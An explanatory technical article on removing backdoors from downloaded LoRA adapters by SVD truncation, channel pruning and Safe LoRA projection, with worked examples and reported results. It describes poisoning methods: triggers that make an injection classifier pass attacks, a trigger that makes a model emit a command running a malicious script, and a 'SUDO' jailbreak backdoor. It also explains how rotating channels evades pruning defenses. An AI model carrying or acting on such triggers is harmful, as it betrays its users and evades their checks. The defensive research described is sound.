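# Sanitizing untrusted low-rank adapters at load time by projection and pruning

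## What is a low-rank adapter, and what does sanitizing one mean?

A low-rank adapter is a small file of weights that changes how a large language model behaves without replacing the model. Developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to specialize a general model for one task, such as answering medical questions or writing database queries, while training less than 1% as many parameters as the model contains. They can publish the adapter by itself, and anyone with the same base model can attach it. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports that public hubs such as Hugging Face host hundreds of thousands of adapters. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) notes that most come from individual developers and that no authority certifies them.

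A downloaded adapter may do its advertised job well and still make the model misbehave in circumstances its author chose. Sanitizing an adapter means editing its weights before use to remove the harmful behavior while keeping the useful skill. A user could instead screen adapters and reject suspicious ones, or monitor the model while it runs, but sanitizing is meant for users who want to keep the adapter.

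### The update and its rank

A language model consists largely of weight matrices. Each matrix W takes in a list of numbers x, the activation that reaches that layer, and returns Wx. LoRA training leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices beside it. A has r rows and as many columns as x has entries; B has r columns and as many rows as the layer's output has entries. The adapted layer then computes

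h = Wx + βBAx,

and the product ΔW = βBA is the update. The scale factor β is usually α/r, where α is a constant in the adapter's configuration file. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, for example, train adapters with r = 8 and α = 16, which makes β equal to 2.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. The rank of ΔW cannot exceed r, because Ax has only r entries, however long x is, and B turns them into a weighted sum of its r columns. Every change the adapter makes to the layer's output therefore lies in the space those columns span. A small r also keeps the file small. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while A and B at r = 16 have 131,072 in total.

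The product BA is a sum of r pieces, each the product of one column of B and the matching row of A, a pair called a rank channel. The row measures how strongly the input matches some pattern, and the layer adds the column to its output in proportion to that match. A backdoor may not be confined to one channel, because the channels depend partly on how the product is split into B and A. For any invertible r-by-r matrix R, the factors BR and R⁻¹A have the same product as B and A, so two files can differ in every channel and still produce the same model.

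### Loading beside the base, or merging into it

Software can apply an adapter in two ways. It can keep A and B in memory and add βB(Ax) to each layer's output as the model runs, which makes it easy to switch or remove adapters. Or it can merge the adapter into the model by computing W + ΔW once and storing the sum in place of W, which avoids the extra computation at each step. Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide describes both methods. Apart from rounding, they give the same outputs. The difference matters to a defender because a merged model no longer contains A and B separately, though someone with the original base weights can still subtract them from the merged weights to recover ΔW.

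The same guide lists details that a sanitizing tool has to read correctly. One option sets β to α/√r instead of α/r, which makes the update 2.8 times as strong at r = 8 with the same A and B. Another, called DoRA, trains a separate magnitude for the adapted weights. An adapter can also include whole saved layers, such as a custom output head for classification. These layers are not low-rank, and editing only A and B would leave them unchanged.

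### Singular directions

Since the rank channels depend on how the author happened to store the update, most defenses work with a description that depends only on ΔW. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

The vectors v₁, v₂ and so on are input directions of length one, all at right angles to each other. The u vectors are output directions with the same properties. The σ values are strengths, ordered by convention from largest to smallest. An input along v₁ produces an output only along u₁, scaled by σ₁. Each term of the sum is called a singular direction. When the strengths all differ, the decomposition is unique except that the signs of a matching u and v can be flipped together, so it is otherwise the same for every file that encodes the same update.

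Keeping the k terms with the largest singular values gives the rank-k matrix closest to the original, as measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. Singular values measure only the size of a change to the layer, so a large one may reflect the advertised skill, the backdoor or some of each.

Running an SVD on a full 4,096-by-4,096 matrix for every adapted layer would be slow, and the thin factors make it unnecessary. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use a standard shortcut. They first factor B into Q_B·R_B and Aᵀ into Q_A·R_A, where the columns of each Q are perpendicular unit vectors and each R is only r by r. Then

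BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ,

and the small matrix in the middle has the same nonzero singular values as BA. With r = 16, the computer decomposes a 16-by-16 matrix, multiplies the resulting vectors by Q_B and Q_A to recover the full-length directions, and multiplies the strengths by β.

### Backdoors, triggers and attack success

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) define a trigger as a set of strings and a rule for inserting them into a prompt. The attack succeeds if the model gives the attacker's chosen response to the altered prompt and behaves normally on prompts without the trigger. In their survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat a trigger more broadly as a kind of conditional pattern, because later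 attacks have used long text templates, themes and cues that work across languages. A fixed phrase is the simplest case of such a pattern.

Lelle's experiment shows that an attacker can compromise an adapter with only a few poisoned examples. The adapter's advertised task was to label prompts as benign or as attempted prompt injections, which are inputs that try to hijack a model's instructions. Lelle added 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones. Each was an injection that began with the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and was labeled "benign". The resulting adapter labeled every injection in the test set that began with the phrase as benign. Its accuracy on ordinary test prompts was 95.7%, the same as that of an adapter trained without poisoned examples, so a user who checked only the advertised task would not have noticed the poisoning.

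The usual measure of such an attack is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts on which the attacker's intended behavior appears. For a backdoor, the test prompts contain the trigger, and the ASR depends heavily on which version of the trigger the tester uses. Fu and Gao poisoned an adapter for a model with three billion parameters and measured an ASR of 100% with the exact training trigger, but only 5.4% when they averaged over 20 varied suffixes. An ASR of zero after sanitizing likewise applies only to the triggers that the tester tried.

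### Lost refusals are a different harm

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and an adapter can weaken that training in general, without a trigger. Li and colleagues call this safety alignment drift and distinguish it from backdoor insertion, where the bad behavior depends on a specific condition in the input. Drift can happen by accident. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) took 100 ordinary instructions and rewrote each in four ways that were progressively more likely to make the model refuse, while keeping the original benign answers. LoRA training on the rewrites that most often drew refusals made the model more harmful on unrelated dangerous requests. Training on the original instructions barely changed its harmfulness score, which went from 1.01 to 1.00.

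The field's vocabulary blurs the distinction between planting a hidden trigger and weakening a model's safety training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports an attack success rate (ASR) between 0.72 and 0.79 for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model after LoRA training on harmful data. This ASR measures how often harmful requests get past the model's safety training, not how often a hidden trigger works. Some attacks combine the two harms. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes a jailbreak backdoor in which the word "SUDO" makes a model comply with malicious requests. For attacks of this type, *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counts any non-refusal of a triggered harmful request as a success. A high score could therefore come from a working trigger or from a model that no longer refuses harmful requests even without one. Running the same harmful prompts again without the trigger would distinguish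 the two cases.

The distinction also changes what counts as a successful repair. Kim and colleagues require the edited model to answer a triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent and to behave as before on ordinary prompts. These conditions suit a backdoor, but if the adapter has weakened refusals across all prompts, a repair that fully meets both conditions preserves the damage. *Safe LoRA* (2024) instead aims to retain the model's alignment after LoRA training, but a good result there is not by itself evidence against hidden triggers.

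### What the defender knows

Lelle describes a defender who has just downloaded an adapter. The defender has the genuine base model, which its publisher versions openly and anyone can verify by its hash, a short fingerprint of the file. The defender can also read every number in A and B, knows the advertised task and can run test prompts, but lacks the training data, the trigger and any dependable information about the author. Chen and colleagues estimate that about 89% of shared adapters either come without their training data or were trained on public datasets. Even an honest author's name offers limited assurance, because the attack Chen and colleagues describe starts from someone else's clean adapter, merges a poisoned one into it and republishes the result.

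In Lelle's account, the attacker controls the training data and procedure and can test the adapter for as long as they like before publishing it, but cannot alter the base model or the user's software. The defender therefore has one advantage, which is that everything untrustworthy is in ΔW, and the defender knows ΔW exactly.

A user who wants to sanitize an adapter at load time also has only seconds or minutes, which is too short for a new training run. Fu and Gao assume the user has 12 clean prompts and cannot fine-tune the whole model, and their edit takes under five seconds. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes less than 20 seconds to build a correction that adjusts the model's activations as it runs and leaves the adapter's weights unchanged.

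Other work on removing backdoors makes different assumptions about what the defender knows and can access, and its results carry over only in part. Kim and colleagues assume that the defender knows the trigger but has no clean base model. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the defender has the pretrained weights, the suspect weights and a few clean samples, which is close to the LoRA setting. But the "adapter" in its main experiments is the component that connects an image encoder to a language model, not a pair of thin matrices. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues restrict the defender more than Lelle does, allowing access to the adapter's weights but no way to run the model.

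### Between loading everything and deleting everything

A user can always load the adapter unchanged, which keeps all of its skill and risk, or set B to zero. With B at zero, BAx is zero for every input, whatever A contains, and the model is the base model again. LoRA training normally starts from B = 0, so this returns the adapter to its state before training. It removes any backdoor in the update and any damage that the update did to refusals, but also everything the user downloaded the adapter for. Fu and Gao prove that a defense which projects out one output direction after another also reduces B to zero once it has removed every direction that B's columns span.

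Every sanitizing method lies somewhere between these two points. Simply turning down β would also land there, but it weakens skill and backdoor in the same proportion. A useful defense has to be selective, and a small made-up update shows what makes that easy or hard:

ΔW = 2·e₁f₁ᵀ + 3·b f₂ᵀ.

Here f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. An ordinary task prompt produces f₁, and the trigger produces f₂. The vector e₁ represents the correct task output, and the unit vector b represents the payload, which is the output the attacker wants. A task input yields 2e₁ and a trigger yields 3b. In case A, b is perpendicular to e₁. In case B, b lies halfway between e₁ and e₂.

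| | Payload b | Singular values | Strongest input direction | Strongest output direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | e₂ | 3 and 2 | f₂ | e₂ |
| Case B | (e₁ + e₂)/√2 | 3.38 and 1.26 | 0.50f₁ + 0.87f₂ | 0.84e₁ + 0.54e₂ |

In case A, the SVD separates the two behaviors perfectly, with one singular direction for the backdoor and the other for the task. In case B, each singular direction contains some of both, because the SVD must return perpendicular output directions and the task and the payload are not perpendicular. The author of the adapter could still have stored the two behaviors in separate rank channels, but the defender has no way of knowing that. Separating the behaviors in a real adapter is harder still. Fu and Gao's smallest model has 168 adapted matrices with nonlinear layers between them, and the defender is not given f₁ and f₂.

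## Does deleting some of an adapter's rank components remove a backdoor?

Deleting part of an adapter removes a backdoor if the deleted components carry it. In a comparison by Fu and Gao, deleting the strongest singular direction from every adapted matrix reduced the attack success rate to zero. Deleting one rank channel from each matrix left it at 29% or 49%, depending on how they chose the channel. A defender usually has to choose what to delete without knowing the trigger, and neither a component's strength nor its activity on ordinary prompts reliably indicates what it does.

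### Dropping the weakest or the strongest singular directions

Truncation deletes singular directions from an adapter. A defender computes the SVD of ΔW for each adapted matrix, removes the chosen terms from the sum and saves the rest as a new pair of thin factors. One way to build these factors is to multiply each remaining uᵢ by √σᵢ to form a column of the new B, and each remaining vᵢᵀ by √σᵢ to form the matching row of the new A. The σ values already include the scale factor β, so the new configuration file should set α equal to the new rank, which makes β equal to 1. Truncation needs no prompts or training.

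Dropping an adapter's weakest directions compresses it. *Post-Optimization Adaptive Rank Allocation for LoRA* (2026) pools the singular values of all layers and sets one threshold so that the number of directions kept matches a budget. Layers with larger singular values keep more directions, and a layer whose values all fall below the threshold loses its entire update. The goal is a smaller file that behaves like the original, so a compression method that succeeds will also preserve a strong backdoor.

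Case A from the previous section shows the problem in miniature. Its update is

ΔW = 2·e₁f₁ᵀ + 3·e₂f₂ᵀ,

where the first term is the task and the second is the backdoor. Dropping the weakest direction leaves 3·e₂f₂ᵀ. An ordinary prompt f₁ then gets nothing from the adapter, and the trigger f₂ still produces the full payload. Dropping the strongest direction leaves 2·e₁f₁ᵀ, which is the task without the backdoor. In case B, where the payload b overlaps with the task output e₁, neither deletion is clean:

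| | Task output along e₁, ordinary prompt | Payload along b, triggered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Either case, unedited | 2 | 3 |
| Case A, weakest direction dropped | 0 | 3 |
| Case A, strongest direction dropped | 2 | 0 |
| Case B, weakest direction dropped | 1.41 | 2.87 |
| Case B, strongest direction dropped | 0.59 | 0.13 |

In case B, dropping the strongest direction removes 96% of the payload but also 70% of the task output. On ordinary prompts, the edited adapter also produces an output of 0.91 along −e₂, where the unedited adapter produced none.

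Dropping the strongest direction helps here only because the backdoor is stronger than the task. If the task had strength 3 and the backdoor had strength 2, the adapter would be ΔW = 3·e₁f₁ᵀ + 2·e₂f₂ᵀ. The singular values would still be 3 and 2, but dropping the strongest direction would delete the task and keep the backdoor. No rule based only on singular values can remove the backdoor and keep the task in both adapters.

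### Pruning neurons in image classifiers

Pruning by activity or sensitivity is older than LoRA. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) uses the observation that triggered inputs activate neurons that are otherwise dormant. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in a late layer, and removes neurons starting with the least active. In tests on face, speech and traffic-sign recognition, the attacks began to fail only after the defender had removed between 68% and 82% of the neurons. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed close to the original network's, which suggests that these networks had a lot of spare capacity. The full method then fine-tunes the pruned network on clean data.

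Later attacks did not always leave the backdoor in dormant neurons. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) describes an attack that generates a different trigger for each class the attacker might want the classifier to output. Pruning dormant neurons to defend against this attack reduced accuracy on clean images considerably more than it reduced the attack success rate, at every pruning level.

*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) introduced adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which selects neurons by sensitivity instead of activity. It perturbs neurons in the way that most harms the network's predictions, then prunes the most vulnerable ones. The defender needs some clean data but not the trigger. Phan, Xiao and colleagues tested ANP in *Clean & Compact*, using 1% of the clean training data against six attacks on an image classifier. The average attack success rate fell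 from 99.4% to 2.3%, and accuracy fell from 93.7% to 90.5%.

### Rank channels are not neurons

Fu and Gao adapted Fine-Pruning and ANP to LoRA by treating each rank channel as a neuron. Their version of Fine-Pruning deletes the channels with the lowest activation but skips the fine-tuning that normally follows. Their "ANP-style" version deletes the channels most sensitive to the trigger, so unlike the original ANP, it requires knowing the trigger or at least guessing it.

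The analogy between neurons and rank components is imperfect because an adapter's rank components can be mixed without changing the model. An image classifier applies a nonlinear function to each neuron's value separately, so mixing two neurons would change what the network computes. An adapter has no nonlinear function between A and B, so anyone who saves one can choose an invertible matrix R and store BR and R⁻¹A in place of B and A.

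In Case A, suppose the adapter's author stores the task in one channel, with column 2e₁ and row f₁ᵀ, and the backdoor in another, with column 3e₂ and row f₂ᵀ. Ordinary prompts produce an activation of 1 in the task channel and 0 in the backdoor channel. Pruning the dormant channel removes the backdoor without affecting the task.

Now suppose the author rotates the two channels by 45 degrees before saving. The file then contains

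- a channel with column (2e₁ + 3e₂)/√2 and row (f₁ + f₂)ᵀ/√2, and
- a channel with column (−2e₁ + 3e₂)/√2 and row (−f₁ + f₂)ᵀ/√2.

The two channels sum to the same ΔW, so the model behaves identically. An ordinary prompt and the trigger each activate both channels with a magnitude of 0.71, so neither channel is dormant or more sensitive to the trigger. If the defender deletes the second channel, the remaining update is ½(2e₁ + 3e₂)(f₁ + f₂)ᵀ. The trigger still produces half of the payload, and ordinary prompts, which produced none of it before pruning, now produce half as well.

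Rescaling alone can also mislead a defender. Multiplying a column of B by ten and dividing the matching row of A by ten leaves ΔW unchanged but makes the channel look only a tenth as active. Fu and Gao also tested versions that weight each channel's score by the length of its column in B, which corrects for rescaling but not for rotation.

The singular directions of ΔW do not depend on how the file is factored, but those of B do, since replacing B with BR can change them. A defender could therefore rebuild the file from the SVD of ΔW before pruning. Each channel would then be a singular direction, and its activity would depend on the update instead of on how the author stored it. In case A, this would find the backdoor even with the strengths reversed, because ordinary prompts never activate f₂. It would not solve case B, where ordinary prompts activate both directions.

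### Do backdoors sit in the strongest directions?

Deleting an adapter's strongest directions makes sense only if backdoors tend to lie in them. They may, because many backdoors just connect a fixed trigger to a fixed response, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues argue that such a simple mapping can dominate an update. An advertised skill, such as answering medical questions, has to handle far more varied inputs.

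Some of the evidence comes from image classifiers. Phan and colleagues decomposed the convolutional layers of backdoored networks and scaled down, without deleting, every component whose singular value was more than a set number of standard deviations above the mean. As they lowered this threshold, the network's internal response to triggered images shrank toward its response to clean images, which hardly changed.

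Scaling alone reduced the ASR of four attacks from at least 98% to between 1.5% and 14.3%. Accuracy fell from about 94% to between 88% and 92%. The full method also fine-tunes the network on synthetic images, which brought the ASR below 5% and recovered some of the accuracy. Fine-tuning without scaling left the ASR at 79% or higher, so scaling caused most of the reduction. Phan and colleagues also trained backdoors to withstand the defense by applying the scaling step after every round of training, and the defense still kept the ASR below 4%.

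These results do not carry over directly to adapters. Phan and colleagues decomposed a network's full weights, while an adapter contains only a small update. Their networks were also classifiers with few possible outputs.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared the singular values of clean and poisoned adapters for three language models with two to three billion parameters, using the attention matrices of one late layer. Their measures included the largest singular value's share of the sum of all of them, and entropy, which is low when a few values dominate. The singular values of poisoned adapters tended to be more concentrated, but the two groups overlapped.

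A common way to express such a difference is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one (or lower, if poisoned adapters tend to score lower). Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect measure gives 1. The share of the largest singular value had an average AUC between 0.75 and 0.83, depending on the model. The size of the largest singular value was less informative, at 0.62 to 0.65. No single measure was best for all three models, and their detector combines 20 of them.

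The same researchers also took the strongest output direction in one attention matrix of a Llama model, listed the 20 words it promotes most, and looked for variants of the payload word "HACKED". They recorded position 21 if the list contained none. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, the first variant appeared at position 4.75 on average. The average was 9.59 at 3% poisoning and 20.35 at 1%, so at 1% the payload was usually missing. Inspecting the strongest direction can therefore expose the payload of a strong backdoor, but may not if the backdoor is weakly trained.

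Researchers who audit models for hidden behavior have used truncation for the opposite purpose. They keep only the strongest direction of each update, hoping to preserve the hidden behavior while removing what the model learned about concealing it. This has worked well or poorly depending on the kind of training that implanted the behavior. For an adapter with many hidden habits, keeping a single direction revealed none of them, and auditors had to keep two or three before any appeared.

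### Evidence against concentration

Lelle reached the opposite conclusion about singular values. Lelle compared 30 poisoned adapters with four clean ones, all trained for the same prompt-injection task on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Most measures of how concentrated an update was in a few singular directions had an AUC between 0.52 and 0.64, close to guessing. Lelle therefore rejected the hypothesis that a backdoor appears as one dominant singular direction. The poisoned adapters instead had slightly larger updates across many matrices, by about 2% to 3% in the MLP blocks, which process each token separately, and 0.4% to 1.4% in the attention matrices.

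Lelle's figures are more mixed than this conclusion suggests. The entropy of the singular values in the MLP matrices separated poisoned from clean adapters with an AUC of 0.917, and the poisoned adapters tended to have lower entropy, as the concentration hypothesis predicts. But the sample was small, with only four clean and 30 poisoned adapters. The AUC means that the poisoned adapter had the lower entropy in 110 of the 120 clean-poisoned pairs.

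The two studies also differ in ways that could explain their results. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used hundreds of adapters trained for many tasks and examined attention matrices in a single layer. Lelle used one task and examined all 196 adapted matrices. The signal was clearest in the MLP matrices, which the other study left out.

More importantly for sanitizing, neither comparison shows which direction to delete. Both studies test whether poisoned adapters have different singular values from clean ones. But a clean adapter can also have a dominant direction, and a poisoned adapter's leading direction can carry the backdoor even when its singular values match those of a clean one. A backdoor can also use a direction that the useful skill already relies on. In Fu and Gao's poisoned adapter, the strongest of the eight directions accounted for 44.6% of an update's squared size on average,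 with a range of 21% to 92% across matrices. If all eight had been equal, each would have accounted for 12.5%. Deleting the strongest direction is therefore a large edit, but these figures don't show whether it removes the backdoor.

Lelle also tested cause and effect, though for whole matrices and not for directions within them. Lelle ran a poisoned adapter on 30 triggered prompts and replaced the outputs of selected matrices with those of a clean adapter, four layers at a time. Without replacement, the ASR was 73.3%. Replacing the outputs of the last matrix in each MLP block in layers 18 to 21 reduced it to 3.3%. Replacing the outputs of the attention value matrices never reduced it below 46.7%.

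The experiment used only one poisoned and one clean adapter, but it suggests that some matrices matter much more than others. If so, deleting the same number of directions from all 196 matrices would do unnecessary damage in many of them. The matrices that grow most under poisoning are also not necessarily the ones to edit. In Lelle's adapters, a different MLP matrix grew the most, and replacing its outputs had a weaker effect.

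Lelle also found that, on a simple classification task, a backdoor can need more rank than the task does. With 25 poisoned examples, adapters of rank 8 reached an average ASR of 52.8%, while adapters of rank 16 and rank 32 reached 100%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was nearly the same at all three ranks (95.4% to 96.6%). But training at rank 8 differs from cutting a finished rank-16 adapter down to rank 8, because training can rearrange both behaviors to fit the lower rank.

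### What happened when Fu and Gao deleted components

Fu and Gao tested the deletions on a rank-8 adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B. They trained the adapter on 1,000 ordinary technical instructions and 50 poisoned ones. Each poisoned instruction ended with the comment "/* cf_debug_mode */", and its answer was a shell command that downloads and runs a malicious script. To delete one component, they removed one from each of the 168 adapted matrices.

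Fu and Gao's main test has 240 queries, made by adding each of 20 suffixes to each of 12 instructions. The suffixes include the exact trigger, close variants of it and unrelated strings such as "hello". The 12 instructions also serve as calibration prompts, so they added a second test of 1,000 queries built from 50 other instructions.

| Components deleted | Number (of 8) | ASR, 240 queries | ASR, 1,000 queries | Reduction in the size of B | Perplexity |
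|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.4% | 70.3% | 0% | – |
| Least active channel | 1 | 49.2% | – | 6.3% | – |
| Most trigger-sensitive channel | 1 | 28.7% | – | 6.5% | – |
| Strongest singular direction | 1 | 0.0% | – | 35.6% | 31.17 |
| Random channels | 2 | 5.4% | – | 13.4% | 28.56 |
| Most trigger-sensitive channels | 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.5% | 26.87 |
| Least active channels | 4 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 29.2% | 26.49 |
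| Everything (B set to zero) | 8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 24.59 |

A dash means that Fu and Gao give no figure in this comparison. They did not test the deletion of the weakest singular directions.

Both kinds of channel pruning left a working backdoor when they deleted only one component. Fu and Gao attribute this to the backdoor being spread over several channels.

The reductions in the size of B support this. If all eight columns of B had the same length, deleting one would reduce the size of B by 6.5%, deleting two by 13.4% and deleting four by 29.3%. The measured reductions almost exactly match these figures, so no channel was much larger than the others. Deleting the strongest singular direction, by contrast, reduced the size of B by 35.6%, which removed more than half of its squared size. Some of the advantage of singular directions in this test may therefore come from the much larger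 edit rather than from finding the backdoor more precisely.

### Choosing the number of components with a known trigger

The channel methods did much better when Fu and Gao tuned the number of deleted channels. They ran triggered queries after each deletion and chose the smallest number of deletions that stopped the attack. That number was four when they deleted the least active channels and two when they deleted the most trigger-sensitive ones. Weighting the scores by column length did not change either number. Deleting the two most trigger-sensitive channels stopped the backdoor on both tests and was a much smaller edit than deleting the strongest singular direction.

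This tuning assumes that the defender has the trigger, or something close enough to activate the backdoor. Without it, the ASR appears to be zero from the start, so the defender cannot tell whether deleting two channels is enough or four are needed. Fu and Gao therefore call the tuned setting an "oracle" and also report results with one deleted component, fixed in advance.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger could instead delete channels until the advertised skill begins to suffer. That rule suited the image classifiers in *Fine-Pruning*, which kept most of their accuracy after losing more than two-thirds of the neurons in a layer. An adapter with eight channels per matrix has fewer channels to try deleting, and its skill may start to decline before the backdoor fails.

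Random deletion is a useful check on how much the channel scores contribute. Deleting two random channels from each matrix, a quarter of the total, reduced the ASR from 60.4% to 5.4% without any information about the trigger. Deleting the two most trigger-sensitive channels reduced it to zero, so the scores helped, but random deletion achieved most of the reduction. This backdoor was evidently fragile, but others are less so. Fu and Gao found one on a different model that was spread redundantly over all eight channels.

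The last row of the table, with B set to zero, shows the base model without the adapter and is the baseline for side effects. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a set of reference answers, so lower is better. The base model scored 24.59, and every partial deletion in the table scored worse. Deleting the strongest singular direction gave the highest perplexity, 31.17. By this measure, the user would have been better off without the adapter. But perplexity does not test whether the adapter still performs its advertised task, and Fu and Gao warn against using it as a substitute for testing that.

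They ran a test of that kind on a second poisoned adapter, which had learned to begin its answers with a fixed heading. Before any edit, it used the heading in all 50 answers to new instructions, and its ASR on the 240 queries was 25.0%. The base model alone never used the heading. Deleting the four least active channels reduced the ASR to zero, and the adapter still used the heading in 94% of answers. Deleting the two most trigger-sensitive channels preserved the heading in 98% of answers but left an ASR of 4.6%. Deleting two channels had been enough to stop the first adapter's backdoor, so a defender who reused that number here would have left the second adapter's backdoor partly working.

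## Can an adapter be projected onto a safety-aligned subspace?

Several methods try to repair an adapter by comparing it with the weight changes that made its base model safe. The best known, Safe LoRA, restored refusals after harmful fine-tuning in many tests and failed in others. It does not project the update in the mathematical sense, although it is usually described that way, and it may work largely by weakening the parts of the adapter it edits. Its original tests used adapters that make a model comply with harmful requests in general, not adapters with hidden triggers.

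### How Safe LoRA edits an update

Hsu, Tsai and colleagues introduced the method in *Safe LoRA*. Developers of open models often publish both a pretrained checkpoint, which only continues text, and a chat model that they made from it by further training. For each adapted matrix, Safe LoRA subtracts one from the other:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned.

W_aligned comes from the chat model to which the user attaches the adapter, and W_unaligned is the same matrix in the pretrained checkpoint. Hsu and colleagues call V the alignment matrix and treat its directions as a safety-aligned subspace. They hypothesize that an adapter weakens refusals when its updates depart from those directions.

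The edit has three steps:

1. Build a square matrix C from V.
2. Compute CΔW and its cosine similarity to ΔW, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers.
3. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise leave ΔW alone.

Since ΔW = βBA, the software can make the replacement by storing CB in place of B. A stays the same and the rank cannot increase. The defender needs both checkpoints but no prompts and no training. Instead of setting τ, the defender can choose K and edit the K matrices with the lowest similarity.

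The unaligned model can also be one whose refusals someone has deliberately removed. Hsu and colleagues made such a model by fine-tuning on a few harmful examples and got results very close to those with the public pretrained checkpoint. A defender can therefore use the public pair of models.

### The exact projector usually changes nothing

*Safe LoRA* gives two formulas for C. The exact one is the textbook projector onto the space that V's columns span:

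Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This formula does something useful when V is tall, with more rows than columns, and its columns are independent. The columns then span only part of the output space, and Ĉ removes whatever lies outside that part. If V is square and invertible, its columns span the whole output space and nothing lies outside it. The algebra gives

Ĉ = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I,

so ĈΔW equals ΔW, the similarity is exactly 1, and no threshold below 1 selects the matrix. If V is wide, with more columns than rows, VᵀV has no inverse and the formula is undefined.

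Both problems arise in the models that Hsu and colleagues used. They adapted the query and value matrices of the attention layers. These matrices are 4,096 by 4,096 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, while the value matrices in Llama-3-8B-Instruct have 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns. V is the difference between two fully trained checkpoints, so a square V normally has full rank, even if a few directions account for most of its size.

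The reported results don't fit this algebra. The exact form reduced one adapter's harmfulness score from 4.66 to 1.18 out of 5, whereas an identity matrix would have left it unchanged. Either V did not have full rank, or the inversion of VᵀV was inaccurate. The second explanation is plausible because forming VᵀV squares the ratio between V's largest and smallest singular values, which makes the inverse very sensitive to rounding.

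To project onto a smaller subspace, a defender has to choose which directions of V to keep. The usual method is to take the SVD of V, use its k strongest output directions as the columns of a matrix U_k, and set P = U_kU_kᵀ. If the defender keeps every direction, P is again the identity.

### The fast form is a reweighting

Hsu and colleagues' second formula avoids the inverse:

C = VVᵀ/‖V‖_F,

where ‖V‖_F is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. Computing it took 0.0086 seconds, against 2.17 seconds for the exact form. The example code in the paper uses this version.

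It is not a projection. A projection multiplies each direction by either 0 or 1, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. If V has singular values s₁, s₂ and so on, the fast form multiplies the output along V's i-th output direction by sᵢ²/‖V‖_F, which can be any number from zero upward. Take V = diag(2, 1, 1), the 3-by-3 matrix with those numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then VVᵀ = diag(4, 1, 1) and ‖V‖_F = √6, or about 2.45. Dividing V by ten leaves its directions and their relative strengths unchanged, but shrinks the result tenfold:

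| | V = diag(2, 1, 1) | V/10 = diag(0.2, 0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact projector | diag(1, 1, 1) | diag(1, 1, 1) |
| Fast form C | diag(1.63, 0.41, 0.41) | diag(0.163, 0.041, 0.041) |
| What C does to the output (1, 1, 1) | (1.63, 0.41, 0.41) | (0.163, 0.041, 0.041) |
| Cosine similarity before and after | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The last row shows that the scale of V does not affect which matrices the threshold selects. It affects only how much of the update survives in those matrices.

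The similarity also ignores sign, so ΔW and −ΔW always get the same score. An adapter whose update copies V's strongest directions with a minus sign would partly undo the alignment training, yet it would score the same as one that reinforced the training. A true projector would leave both updates unchanged.

### Results on harmful fine-tuning

The experiments trained rank-8 adapters, each on one of three datasets: 100 harmful examples, 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with the same 100 harmful examples, or about 50,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers to prohibited requests from 1 (safest) to 5. For the summary adapters, utility is the word overlap with reference summaries (ROUGE-1). For the others, it is the score on MT-Bench, a ten-point rating of general answer quality. Each cell below gives scores for the base model, the unedited adapter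 and the edited adapter, in that order.

| Model and training data | Matrices edited | Harmfulness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful only | All | 1.06 → 4.66 → 1.06 | 6.31 → 4.54 → 6.34 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, harmful only | All | 1.10 → 4.64 → 1.10 | 5.18 → 5.85 → 5.05 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, summaries and harmful | About 11% | 1.06 → 2.63 → 1.30 | 34.0% → 50.7% → 49.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, summaries and harmful | About 35% | 1.10 → 1.65 → 1.27 | 28.7% → 49.4% → 49.0% |
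| Gemma, summaries and harmful | – | 1.03 → 3.80 → 2.21 | 32.4% → 50.0% → 46.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | – | 1.06 → 2.25 → 1.09 | 6.31 → 5.06 → 5.62 |

We can learn little about sanitizing from the strong results in the first two rows, because those adapters were trained only on harmful examples and had no useful skill to preserve. After the edit, the model scores almost exactly like the base model, so deleting the adapter would have worked as well.

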